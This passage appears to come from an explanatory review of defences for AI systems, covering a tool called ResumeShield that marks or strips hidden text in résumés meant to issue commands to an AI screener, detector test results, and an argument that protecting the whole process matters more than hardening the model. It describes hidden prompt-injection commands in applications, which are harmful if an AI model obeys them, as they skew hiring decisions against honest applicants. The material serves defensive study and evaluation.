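A separate detector flagged 68 of the 72 résumés with commands and none of the 32 without. The four it missed had commands that a recruiter could see. With only 32 clean résumés, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%.

Barach tested the markers on a simulated screener programmed to obey commands outside them and ignore commands inside them. The markers were therefore bound to get a perfect score, which is no evidence of how well they would work with a real language model. Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes obey a command inside the markers, and calls live tests the most important next step.

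The test may also make the markers look more important than they are for the résumés employers actually receive. Zhang and colleagues found that the text applicants hide mostly lists skills and experience and seldom contains commands. Markers can't stop a model from using these hidden claims, because it is supposed to consider an applicant's skills. Keeping only visible text removes them, but the first version of ResumeShield can't do this for PDFs, the format most applicants use. ResumeShield also can't detect false claims in visible text.

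Honest applicants lose almost nothing when software ignores text that no recruiter could see. Blanking out phrases used in attacks is a little riskier, since a security engineer might describe such attacks in her own résumé. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them, partly because the tools and templates available to an applicant can produce odd formatting.

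### Protecting the whole system

ResumeShield changes the model's input without changing the model. Raff and colleagues think most companies should start with such defences. They reviewed eight cases, most from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, and thought hardening the model was an important part of the remedy in only two. One involved an antivirus program that attackers could buy and take apart. The other involved a face-recognition company that had left its training data and code exposed online.

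One proposed remedy for the Shanghai tax fraud is to register businesses in person and give each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A criminal can't make such a key from a stolen photograph, however good his software is. But honest businesses would have to spend time registering, and a shopkeeper far from the nearest office would spend more than one next door.

This argument is convincing as a criticism of companies that look only at the model, but weaker as a prediction about attackers. The risk levels that Raff and colleagues assign are their own judgements, and they didn't test their remedies against anyone trying to get round them. Attackers can adapt to an office procedure just as they adapt to a model. In-person registration fails if a clerk accepts a forged licence, and a credit-card requirement doesn't stop a thief who has a hundred stolen cards.

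Raff and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect the model to become the easiest target once a company has secured everything else. They say that banks, governments and companies whose models go into other firms' products should harden their most exposed models as well as the systems around them.

Attackers can take the easiest way around a barrier, while honest users usually have to go through all of it. If opening an account takes $20 worth of a customer's time, but criminals can buy a ready-made account for $5, the barrier deters more honest customers than thieves. The operator can find this out before launch by letting testers attack the whole process, including the sign-up page and the help desk, and by counting the honest users who give up at each step.
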